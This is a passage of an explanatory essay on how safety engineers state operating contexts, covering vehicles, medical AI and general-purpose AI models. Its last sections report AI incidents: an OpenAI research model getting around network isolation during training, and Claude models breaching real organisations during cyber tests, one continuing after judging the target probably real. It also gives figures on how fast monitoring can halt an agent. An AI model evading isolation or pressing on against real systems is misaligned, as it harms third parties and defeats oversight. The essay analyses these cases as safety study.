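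That argument did not cover queues, in which a modest increase in requests can turn almost no delay into a long one. To predict the queue, Waymo would have had to combine the size of its fleet, the number of its assistants and the rate at which vehicles ask for help at dark signals. The company presumably had these figures, but it called the outage "a novel challenge", which suggests that it had not tested the fleet under such a load. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, argued that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the vehicles can handle an earthquake.

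The hindsight objection is strongest for Epic. Epic knew which definition of sepsis it had used, but nobody could know the model's accuracy at Michigan without measuring it there. A context specification could only have shown the hospital that it needed to take that measurement. Hospitals could have done so with fairly little work, though, because the Michigan study used existing records. A hospital with similar records could run the model on past patients before relying on its alarms.

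Engineers can look for missing lines in a context description without knowing how the system will fail. When they move the system to a new context, they can list the old and new range of each condition and examine any that changed. This comparison would have flagged horizontal velocity for Ariane 5, running time and target speed for the Patriot, the definition of sepsis for Epic's model, and the number of vehicles for Waymo. It works only for listed conditions. Velocity is an obvious entry for a rocket, but the number of simultaneous requests is easier to overlook when describing city streets.

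Adding a line after each failure is slower. Waymo's changes after the power cut concerned dark traffic signals. By July 2026, the mayor had contacted the state about Waymo vehicles making traffic worse on Independence Day (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). In November, California ordered the company off the state's freeways after what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

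Outsiders can compare old and new conditions only if they know what has changed. San Francisco's agencies want companies to update their emergency plans when their fleets or service areas grow, and to consult the city about those plans. Waymo told the commission that it saw no need to publicly disclose each later change to its operational design domain, because another state agency already publishes descriptions. Those descriptions would help if a company added a new type of road, but a description of where vehicles may drive need not include the size of the fleet.

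The last column of the table shows how much people knew before each failure. The four cases cannot show how often a fuller specification prevents accidents, because each is known for its failure. Engineers also reuse systems successfully without writing down every condition, and nobody investigates those successes.

| Requirement | Context in which it held | Context in which it failed | Missing line | Knowledge before the failure |
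|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5: send correct flight data | Ariane 4's trajectory | Horizontal velocity building up five times as fast | Range of horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds | Engineers had the trajectory and had identified the variable as a risk |
| Patriot: track incoming missiles | A few hours at one site, targets up to 1,500 mph | More than 100 hours, Scuds at 3,750 mph | Maximum time between restarts | The Army had data from which it could calculate the limit |
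| Epic: warn of sepsis | Epic's own evaluation, based on billing codes | Michigan Medicine, with a clinical definition | When sepsis begins and which scores count | Epic knew its definition, but accuracy at Michigan required a new measurement |
| Waymo: cross dark signals without blocking traffic | Smaller outages | Nearly a third of the city without power, 829 vehicles in the area | Extent of the outage and number of vehicles affected at once | People knew that large outages happen, but their effect on the fleet was apparently untested |

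## When the system leaves its stated context

A vehicle can leave its operating context during a journey, for example when rain turns to snow. The pedestrian requirement applies only where the road and brakes allow a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², so the developer needs a second claim that specifies what the vehicle should do when the road becomes too slippery for that.

The York method, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, builds this into the safety case. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Developers support it with one claim about operation inside the stated context and another about operation outside it.

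Even a little time outside the stated context can greatly increase a system's overall rate of harm. Suppose a vehicle spends one hour in every 1,000 outside its context, and causes serious harm at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour inside and 10⁻³ per hour outside. Its overall rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, eleven times the rate inside, and no amount of testing inside the context would reveal the difference.

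Developers can try to prevent exits from the operational design domain (ODD) or prepare for them. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* proposes four generic strategies for ensuring that a vehicle stays within its ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks driving between freight hubs as its example, also makes prevention a core aim but considers exits "inevitable" in an open context. Expecting some exits seems more realistic for weather, because a company can keep its trucks off a mountain road but can't stop a storm from arriving early.

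### Stage 7 of the York method

Stage 7 of SACE deals with operation outside the operational domain model (ODM). Developers begin by describing the conditions the system might meet there and working out which are hazardous. They can include only conditions they can imagine, but even an incomplete analysis is useful. For example, it might show that a drone blown out to sea should not land if it loses contact with its base.

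Developers then decide how the system will recognise the boundary. Its sensors may not measure the condition that the ODM specifies, so it may have to use a proxy. In one example in the guidance, the ODM sets a maximum rainfall intensity, but the car has only the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. The car treats the switch to fast wiping as the limit, which is acceptable because the switch happens below the ODM's maximum.

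Some boundaries are vague. A farm robot's ODM might include rain but not snow. If rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot cannot determine when it has left its ODM.

A system can also cross a boundary repeatedly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that is outside its ODD whenever its communication delay exceeds 250 milliseconds. If the delay fluctuates around that limit, the vehicle may leave and re-enter its ODD rapidly. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, setting different limits for leaving and returning. The vehicle might leave at 250 milliseconds and return only after the delay has stayed below 200 milliseconds for a minute.

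The transition can be dangerous. SACE describes an autonomous ship that hands control to its crew when the channel becomes too narrow. The ship might keep control for too long, or hand it over in a wide channel when the crew are not ready. Road vehicles leave less time for a handover. The guidance cites experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 100 km/h, a car travels nearly a kilometre in that time.

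Developers also define a minimum risk strategy for when the system is outside its stated context, and verify that the system follows it. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise back to a permitted depth, but a car caught in snow it wasn't designed for may have to park. Under the guidance, developers should also document why they accept the remaining risk, because the engineers who make that judgement are usually not the people exposed to the danger.

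### When the fallback causes the injury

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

The taxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, which would normally make it pull out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after two cars scrape each other, but not when a person is under the vehicle.

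An ODD based on roads and weather would not have helped, because the taxi was on an ordinary street in the area where Cruise ran its service. The false assumption belonged to the fallback, which was safe only if nobody was underneath. A requirement with its context stated might have read:

> After a collision, the vehicle shall stay where it is until its sensors or a person has confirmed that nobody is under it or caught on it.

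California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so they would remain stationary after similar crashes. The following year the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), fined the company $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its crash reports.

Staying put is not always the safest choice, since a vehicle may have stopped on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. Developers therefore have to state and test the context of each fallback. A vehicle that has left its operational design domain (ODD) without detecting it may still be able to drive but not to carry out its fallback. If a fault then occurs, its ability to reach safety could be "a matter of luck", according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*.

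### Monitoring and reduced domains

To detect that it has left its stated context, the system has to compare current conditions with its limits while it operates, which engineers call run-time monitoring. Osborne and Hawkins recommend monitoring the condition that directly affects safety, such as an obscured lens or low friction, instead of its cause, such as rain. Existing technology can reliably detect both of these conditions, but it can't reliably forecast rain at an exact location.

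A vehicle that crosses a limit does not always have to stop. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposed adjusting the ODD during operation to match what the vehicle can still do after a failure. Osborne and Hawkins extended the idea to environmental changes, alone or combined with failures. They call the result a reduced operational domain model.

For the pedestrian requirement, a vehicle that measures only 1.5 m/s² of available braking could enter a reduced domain with a speed limit of 20 km/h. It would then need about 13.1 metres to stop, which is within the required 15 metres. The vehicle would also have to monitor its own speed, because the reduced domain offers no protection if the vehicle fails to slow down when commanded.

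A monitor only detects a problem, so engineers have to specify and verify the response separately. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor detects that a vehicle no longer slows down as quickly as it should. The vehicle could respond by braking earlier, stopping altogether or keeping to less hazardous conditions.

### How well monitors work

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The operational design domain (ODD) required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within the landing cone, a set range of positions and angles.

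The ODD monitor checked only whether the aircraft was inside the landing cone. A second monitor compared four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third checked the network's internal activity for patterns unlike those that had occurred during correct detections.

The researchers used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen in training. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The first three columns of figures give shares of all images, and the last can be calculated from them.

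| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal patterns | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct results. The system was only slightly more reliable on the images they accepted than on the full set. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

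The ODD monitor did little better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random. It could apply the limits of the landing cone accurately because each image's data included the aircraft's position and angle. But those limits did not separate the images the network handled well from the ones it got wrong.

The ODD also excluded fog, but the ODD monitor had no weather data, so it could not detect it. When the researchers added artificial fog, the image-properties monitor accepted 60% of images with the lightest fog, 21% with medium fog and 5% with the heaviest. Every foggy image it accepted was a missed exit from the ODD. A stricter monitor would catch more of the light fog, but this one already rejected 19% of the images with no fog added.

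These results come from one small network and from single images. A monitor on a real aircraft could compare successive images and might do better. The experiment still shows that developers need to measure how often a monitor recognises an exit separately from how often it prevents an error.

### A requirement to recognise every exit

A developer might try to settle the matter by adding another requirement:

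> The vehicle shall recognise every exit from its operating context.

The requirement that the vehicle recognise when it has left its stated context is itself unqualified. The stated context determines what counts as an exit, but the vehicle has to recognise exits under conditions outside that context, which nobody has listed or limited. For example, freezing rain might cover the rain sensor with ice, so that the sensor reports dry weather. The developer could add a monitor for the sensor, but that monitor also works only under certain conditions.

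Some researchers avoid this regress by limiting what they study. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs, because a learned detector "would itself require another ODD". *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests a monitor for perception errors and assumes that another monitor detects exits from the ODD. These limits are reasonable for a research paper, but a company that deploys a vehicle has to address the problems they exclude.

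One reply is to define the context only by attributes the vehicle can measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes the ODD of an automated parking system with numerical ranges for light, rain, visibility and speed, among other things. This helps because a light meter is much easier to test than a network that recognises pedestrians. But such a definition doesn't cover conditions that nobody listed or that no sensor measures, such as the local driving customs that Koopman and Fratrik include in an ODD.

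A conservative margin makes it less likely that measurement error will hide a system's exit from its stated context. Suppose a vehicle may drive only when visibility is at least 100 metres, and its sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the true visibility is 95 metres, the sensor will report more than 100 metres about 31% of the time. If the vehicle requires a reading of at least 120 metres instead, it will fail to detect this exit only about 0.6% of the time.

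The margin makes the vehicle stop more often in conditions where it is allowed to drive. At a true visibility of 110 metres, the stricter limit would stop it about 84% of the time instead of 16%. The calculation assumes that the sensor is working normally. If a fault makes it read 30 metres too high, then at a true visibility of 95 metres the vehicle will fail to detect that it has left its stated context about 69% of the time, even with the margin.

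A margin on one measurement may also fail to cover another. SACE gives the example of a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h, and suggests a simpler operating limit of 12 km/h. If the drone checks only the average wind, it could accept an average of 11 km/h with gusts of 25 km/h.

Geographic limits avoid much of the difficulty because the vehicle can check a planned route against a map before it sets off. A taxi company can keep its vehicles off Canton Avenue, a steep street in Pittsburgh, even if they can't recognise a dangerous slope. These limits work best for fixed features of the road. They still require an accurate position and a current map, and a lane closure can divert traffic from a permitted motorway on to a minor road. They also can't exclude fog or a child who runs into the street.

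These replies don't let the system recognise every exit, but they can end the regress at devices simple enough for engineers to test. The developer can then replace the requirement to recognise every exit with a list of exits and a maximum miss rate for each. By the earlier 3/F rule, the vehicle would have to recognise about 300 exits caused by fog, without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. The test exits have to resemble real ones, including those in which the fog arrives gradually.

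The developer can keep checking these rates after release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests tracking how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall. The trucks' records alone can't show this, because a truck that misses snowfall doesn't record it, but the company could compare them with reports from nearby weather stations.

### When the boundary itself is wrong

If a vehicle brakes less strongly than expected, it may be outside its context because the road is too slippery. Alternatively, the developer may have overestimated how well the vehicle brakes on ordinary roads, in which case the vehicle is still inside its context but the guarantee is wrong.

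Leahy and colleagues argue that developers need methods to tell these two problems apart, and that existing monitors are not designed to do so. The right response depends on which problem has occurred. On a slippery road, the vehicle can slow down until grip returns. If the braking figures are wrong, the developer has to correct them and restrict every vehicle that relies on them.

A single vehicle may have too little information to tell why it braked weakly, but comparing vehicles across a fleet can help. If three out of 500 vehicles brake weakly on the same street on an icy morning, the road is the likely cause. If 400 do so on dry roads across the city, the developer should suspect that the braking figures are wrong.

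An input that is unfamiliar to a learned detector may still be inside the system's operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that developers build an AI system from a model of the ODD, so parts of the real ODD lack adequate coverage. For a car made for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign missing from the training images is inside it. A monitor might flag both as unfamiliar, but only the European sign shows that the developers left part of the ODD uncovered.

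Simulation can help developers find such gaps before release. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance note that it may reveal failures inside limits that developers had considered safe. They use a decision tree to learn new limits from simulated runs, but their example shows that engineers have to check these limits too. Under the same light, visibility and sun conditions, one learned rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h back inside if there is little rain.

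### A limit that nobody enforced

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but a driver has to supervise it. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. A very similar crash killed another driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads like these, where other traffic could cross the car's path, but drivers could still use it there.

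After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. In its report on the Delray Beach crash, it listed Tesla's failure to do this among the causes, along with the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. Tesla maintained that ODD limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

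As Tesla said, a supervising driver changes the safety argument, which then depends on drivers knowing the system's limits and watching the road. The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. Road type is one of the easier limits to enforce, since a map can record it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and checks, including some for drivers using Autopilot's steering function away from controlled-access highways. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether these changes were sufficient.

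UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations body that oversees international vehicle rules, now covers driver assistance of this kind in countries that apply it. Manufacturers must declare "system boundaries", defined as verifiable or measurable limits. When the system detects that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. Manufacturers must also describe how they ensure safety if the system stays active beyond a boundary, much as SACE requires a separate claim for operation outside the context.

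Under the regulation, the system "shall aim to detect" its boundaries, wording that UNECE uses for requirements a system may not always be able to meet. If the system cannot detect a particular boundary, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this does not affect safety. The authority may then have to decide whether a supervising driver is enough protection, which is what Tesla and the NTSB disagreed about. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so these rules would not govern a Tesla in Florida.

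### Narrowing the context until the system passes

If a vehicle can fail a test because of fog, its developer can exclude fog from the stated context. The developer can also exclude night, rain and streets near schools, until the vehicle passes every remaining test.

A safety claim limited to narrow conditions is still honest if the company operates the vehicle only in those conditions. A shuttle that carries people around a hospital site at 15 km/h, in dry weather and daylight, may be useful even if it can do nothing else. The claim becomes misleading if the company tests the shuttle in those conditions and then runs it on wet nights.

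A vehicle can stay within its stated context only if it can check the limits before danger arises. A developer can exclude streets with parked vans and plan routes that avoid them. But excluding "children who step out from behind vans" does not help, because the vehicle can detect that it has left its context only when the child appears. An assessor should reject such an exclusion, even if it is precisely worded.

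Narrowing the context can also make the second claim harder to support, because the vehicle will leave that context more often. Suppose that lowering the maximum rainfall from 10 to 2 mm/h raises the number of exits from 5 to 60 per vehicle per year. If one exit in 100,000 leads to a serious crash, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would go from one such crash every 20 years to more than one every two years. The company could avoid some exits by keeping its vehicles parked when the forecast is poor, but it would then lose business.

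The order in which developers set limits and run tests matters too. Suppose a vehicle fails 20 out of 1,000 simulated runs, and the developer redraws the context to exclude exactly those 20. The vehicle now has a perfect record over the remaining 980 runs, but only because the developer removed the failures. To support a claim that the vehicle is safe within the new limits, the developer needs fresh tests there, chosen without knowing their results.

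Advertising can encourage drivers to use a system outside its limits, even when the engineers have stated those limits correctly. If a company advertises a motorway system as able to drive anywhere, it should expect customers to use it in town. UNECE warns that marketing can lead drivers to overestimate what an assistance system does, and advises manufacturers not to use terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

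## General-purpose AI models without a stated operating context

A company that wants to narrow the operating context of a hospital shuttle can list the paths it may use. The developer of a general-purpose AI model usually has no such list to narrow, because customers use the same model to write letters, analyse data and operate other software. People still want it to meet requirements like this one:

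> The model must never assist with serious harm.

The requirement that a general-purpose AI model give no help with serious harm (X) has the same form as the pedestrian requirement: for every situation e in the set E, the system does X in e. A situation includes the prompt, the conversation so far, the model's tools and permissions, and the user who will act on the result. E contains every combination of these that can arise.

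The prompt alone doesn't determine whether an answer assists with harm. This makes verification harder than the number of possible prompts does, which, like the number of situations on the road, is not the main difficulty. For example, a list of medicines that are dangerous together can help a nurse protect a patient, but it can also help someone commit a poisoning. The user's intention is part of W, the facts about the world, and the model has no direct access to it. The effect of a prompt also depends on the model's tools. If a user writes "delete the old accounts" in a chat window, the model replies with advice, but an agent with the right permissions will delete them.

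Some users also look for failures on purpose. If a provider checks 3 million ordinary conversations and finds none in which the model gave harmful help, it can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. But that result applies only to the operational profile of ordinary users. Someone who wants harmful help tries prompts designed to get it, and can reuse or share one that works.

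A model that refused every prompt would meet a requirement to be safe in all foreseeable situations. Any useful model carries some risk, and the requirement doesn't specify how much is acceptable or in which uses.

### Khlaaf's argument for a context

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that developers should define an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems, as carmakers do for automated vehicles. She wrote the paper at Trail of Bits, a security company.

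Many AI researchers equate safety with alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf instead classifies alignment as a system requirement, because it describes what people want the system to do. Safety engineers also ask what harm a system could cause while doing exactly what its makers intended, so a system that meets those intentions still needs a risk assessment.

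A risk assessment combines the probability of a hazard with its severity, and both depend on how people use the system. If a model copies one number in 1,000 incorrectly, the errors hardly matter for football results, but a hospital that uses it to copy 5,000 drug doses a day would get about five of them wrong. Khlaaf objects that most audits examine a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. She argues that general-purpose models have so many possible applications that it is "intractable" to assess the probability and severity of their hazards.

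Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against airworthiness requirements. They have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She therefore thinks it unproductive to assume that somebody must first work out how to evaluate a model for all conceivable tasks. She recommends assessing risk separately for each intended use.

Her version of the ODD has five main categories. For an assistant that drafts discharge letters in a hospital, a developer might fill them in like this:

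| Khlaaf's category | Possible entry for the hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| Application | Drafting discharge letters for adult patients |
| Users and other people involved | Doctors who check and sign each letter, patients whose records it summarises |
| Vector, or where harm can enter | Patient records as input, with no ability to prescribe or send messages |
| Protected characteristics | Patients' age, disability and language |
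| Assets | Medical records and the hospital's network |

The hospital can now write a testable requirement, for example that each draft must give the correct name and dose of every medicine on the patient's discharge prescription. By the 3/F rule, if 3,000 drafts had no errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 drafts contains an error, as long as the patients stay similar.

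Safety engineers generally assume that a safety case applies to a stated operating context. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both tie safety cases to "a given context". In *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), Terrier considers it necessary to specify the operating context before critical systems can be approved. He reports that engineers formally demonstrated the safe operating domain of an AI system that deals with broken anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) extends the operational design domain (ODD) to aircraft, describing it through the data a system can encounter instead of through scenarios. But the anchor-line system performs only one task, so that demonstration doesn't show that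 anyone could write an ODD for a general-purpose model.

Khlaaf's approach leaves a great deal of work. She lists 17 areas of application and eight kinds of people, which gives 136 pairs, and a single area, human health, ranges from discharge letters to psychotherapy. A provider cannot assess all of these uses and will not hear about many of them. A hospital can assess its own use, but it usually can't inspect how the provider trained the model. The categories also lack defined limits. A tester can't tell from "human health" whether the context includes newborns, so somebody still has to add that detail.

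### Judging a model by what it can do

Customers buy a general-purpose model partly for uses that nobody has thought of yet. A provider that allowed only uses that had already been assessed would be selling a collection of narrow tools.

Relying on intended uses also creates a safety risk, because people who want to cause harm ignore them. An assessment of a model's use for discharge letters does not cover someone who uses the same model to attack the hospital's network. When a new model is better at finding security flaws, the danger grows wherever people can access it.

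Leading developers therefore set many of their safety requirements by capability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve company policies of this kind. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for capabilities that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and a Critical threshold for those that could create unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation in the United States.

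Testers can sometimes assess a model's capabilities without defining E. If a model can't carry out an attack with the best tools, expert help and no safeguards, it can't do so under less favourable conditions either. One test under the most favourable conditions therefore covers the rest, just as a run at 30 km/h with the weakest permitted braking covered the easier cases for the vehicle's brakes. This works only if testers get the best performance out of the model, and METR lists this aim among the common elements of the policies. Testers can't be sure they have succeeded, because a tool invented next year may let the same model do more.

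The argument that a model is incapable of serious harm also fails when testing shows that the model has dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer in that position has to argue instead that its safeguards will prevent the harm, and whether they will depends on who is using the model and what access they have. OpenAI adapts its safeguards to each system's "operating environment".

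Capability thresholds also need a reliable measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal from OpenAI's leaders that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

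Capability thresholds are useful for harms that someone might attempt wherever the model is available. They are little help to the hospital, because a model can be far below every threshold and still copy doses incorrectly. Khlaaf's assessments are better suited to that kind of error, but providers would still need capability tests to address misuse by people who ignore the intended use.

### The EU's two sets of duties

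The EU's AI Act uses both approaches. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must manage the risks of its intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* lists seven requirements for such systems and uses the operational design domain (ODD) to help assess them.

For general-purpose models, the Act attaches the duties to the model itself. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to do this. According to the framework's web page, its risk areas include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are kinds of harm that don't specify who will use the model or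 for what.

Later reviews can take some of the operating context into account. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and has to revise a report if new integrations increase the risk. A model that gains the ability to send emails or make payments may need a new assessment even if nobody has retrained it.

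| | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the duties attach to | A system with an intended purpose | A model, whatever its uses |
| What the provider has to consider | Risks from that purpose and from foreseeable misuse | Risks of large-scale harm |
| When the main duties apply | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Since 2 August 2025 |

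The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties, which cover systems with a more definite operating context, will therefore start more than two years after those for general-purpose models. Until then, if a company builds a CV-screening tool on a general-purpose model, the model's provider has duties under the Act, but the high-risk duties for the tool do not apply.

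### What developers specify instead

Developers who can't list every use can still describe a particular deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, use by employees and release to the public. During research, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies heavily on monitoring and sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. It now trains its leading models without live internet access. Employees can later give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. At that stage OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, live monitoring and controls in the surrounding software.

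Stating the tools and permissions can turn an open requirement into one that engineers can verify:

> When answering billing questions, with permission only to read invoices, the model shall not change any customer's record.

If the software around the model has no way to change a record, no prompt can make the model change one. Engineers can check this by examining the permissions, without listing prompts. The model could still give a customer false advice, and the guarantee lasts only as long as nobody adds a permission.

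Developers can also specify how quickly they will intervene. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being raised, according to Help Net Security. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the two periods run one after the other, an agent could continue for an hour, and one that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, so most of the delay comes before the command. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

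For deliberate misuse, a developer can specify the attacker. The developer might claim, for example, that a person without specialist training who works alone through the public service for up to 40 hours will not obtain a certain kind of dangerous help. Testers can then recruit people who fit the description and record whether any succeed.

If successes come at a constant average rate and ten such testers work for 40 hours each without succeeding, that rate is below one per 133 hours with 95% confidence. A thousand real attackers who spent ten hours each could still succeed up to 75 times on average. Real attackers may also be trained or work together. The description of the attacker is an environment assumption, and the developer has little control over whether it holds.

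Another option is to limit the safety case to one training run. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges the difficulty of making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

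IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the proposal, several senior managers would review the documentation and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The reviewers would all work for the company, so they might have a commercial interest in letting the run continue.

A training run has a much narrower operating context than a product. The developer chooses the tasks, the computers and the network connections, and the public does not take part. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines it describes do not cover internal or external deployment. A model that completes a run safely therefore needs a new safety argument before anyone uses it elsewhere.

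Even the smaller context can contain a false assumption. On 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published the proposal, one of its research models got around the network isolation during training and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Testers can also be wrong about the context of their own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests.

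The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and find hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, according to IT-Online's *Claude has also been infiltrating systems* (2026). The environment was actually connected to the internet, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

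The exercise was safe only if Claude could reach no machines except the practice ones. That statement belonged to W, and it was false. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, and CyberScoop describe what the three models did:

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was probably real but continued |
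| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Noticed the signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The malicious package stayed online for about an hour, roughly as long as OpenAI's monitoring targets could allow an agent to continue.

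Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said "the models did what their evaluation asked", in most cases wrongly believing the environment was not real, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. This explains how the models reached the companies, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was probably real. Anthropic later blamed the models' "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" for harmful actions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

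As in the Ariane and Patriot cases, a single line would have helped:

> Before each run, testers shall confirm that no machine outside the exercise can be reached from the test environment.

A network engineer could check this without knowing anything about Claude. Relying on the model to detect the boundary leads to the same regress as requiring a vehicle to detect every exit from its operating context. In this case, only one of the three models stopped.

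Anthropic's first search for incidents also had a gap. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other cases as serious.

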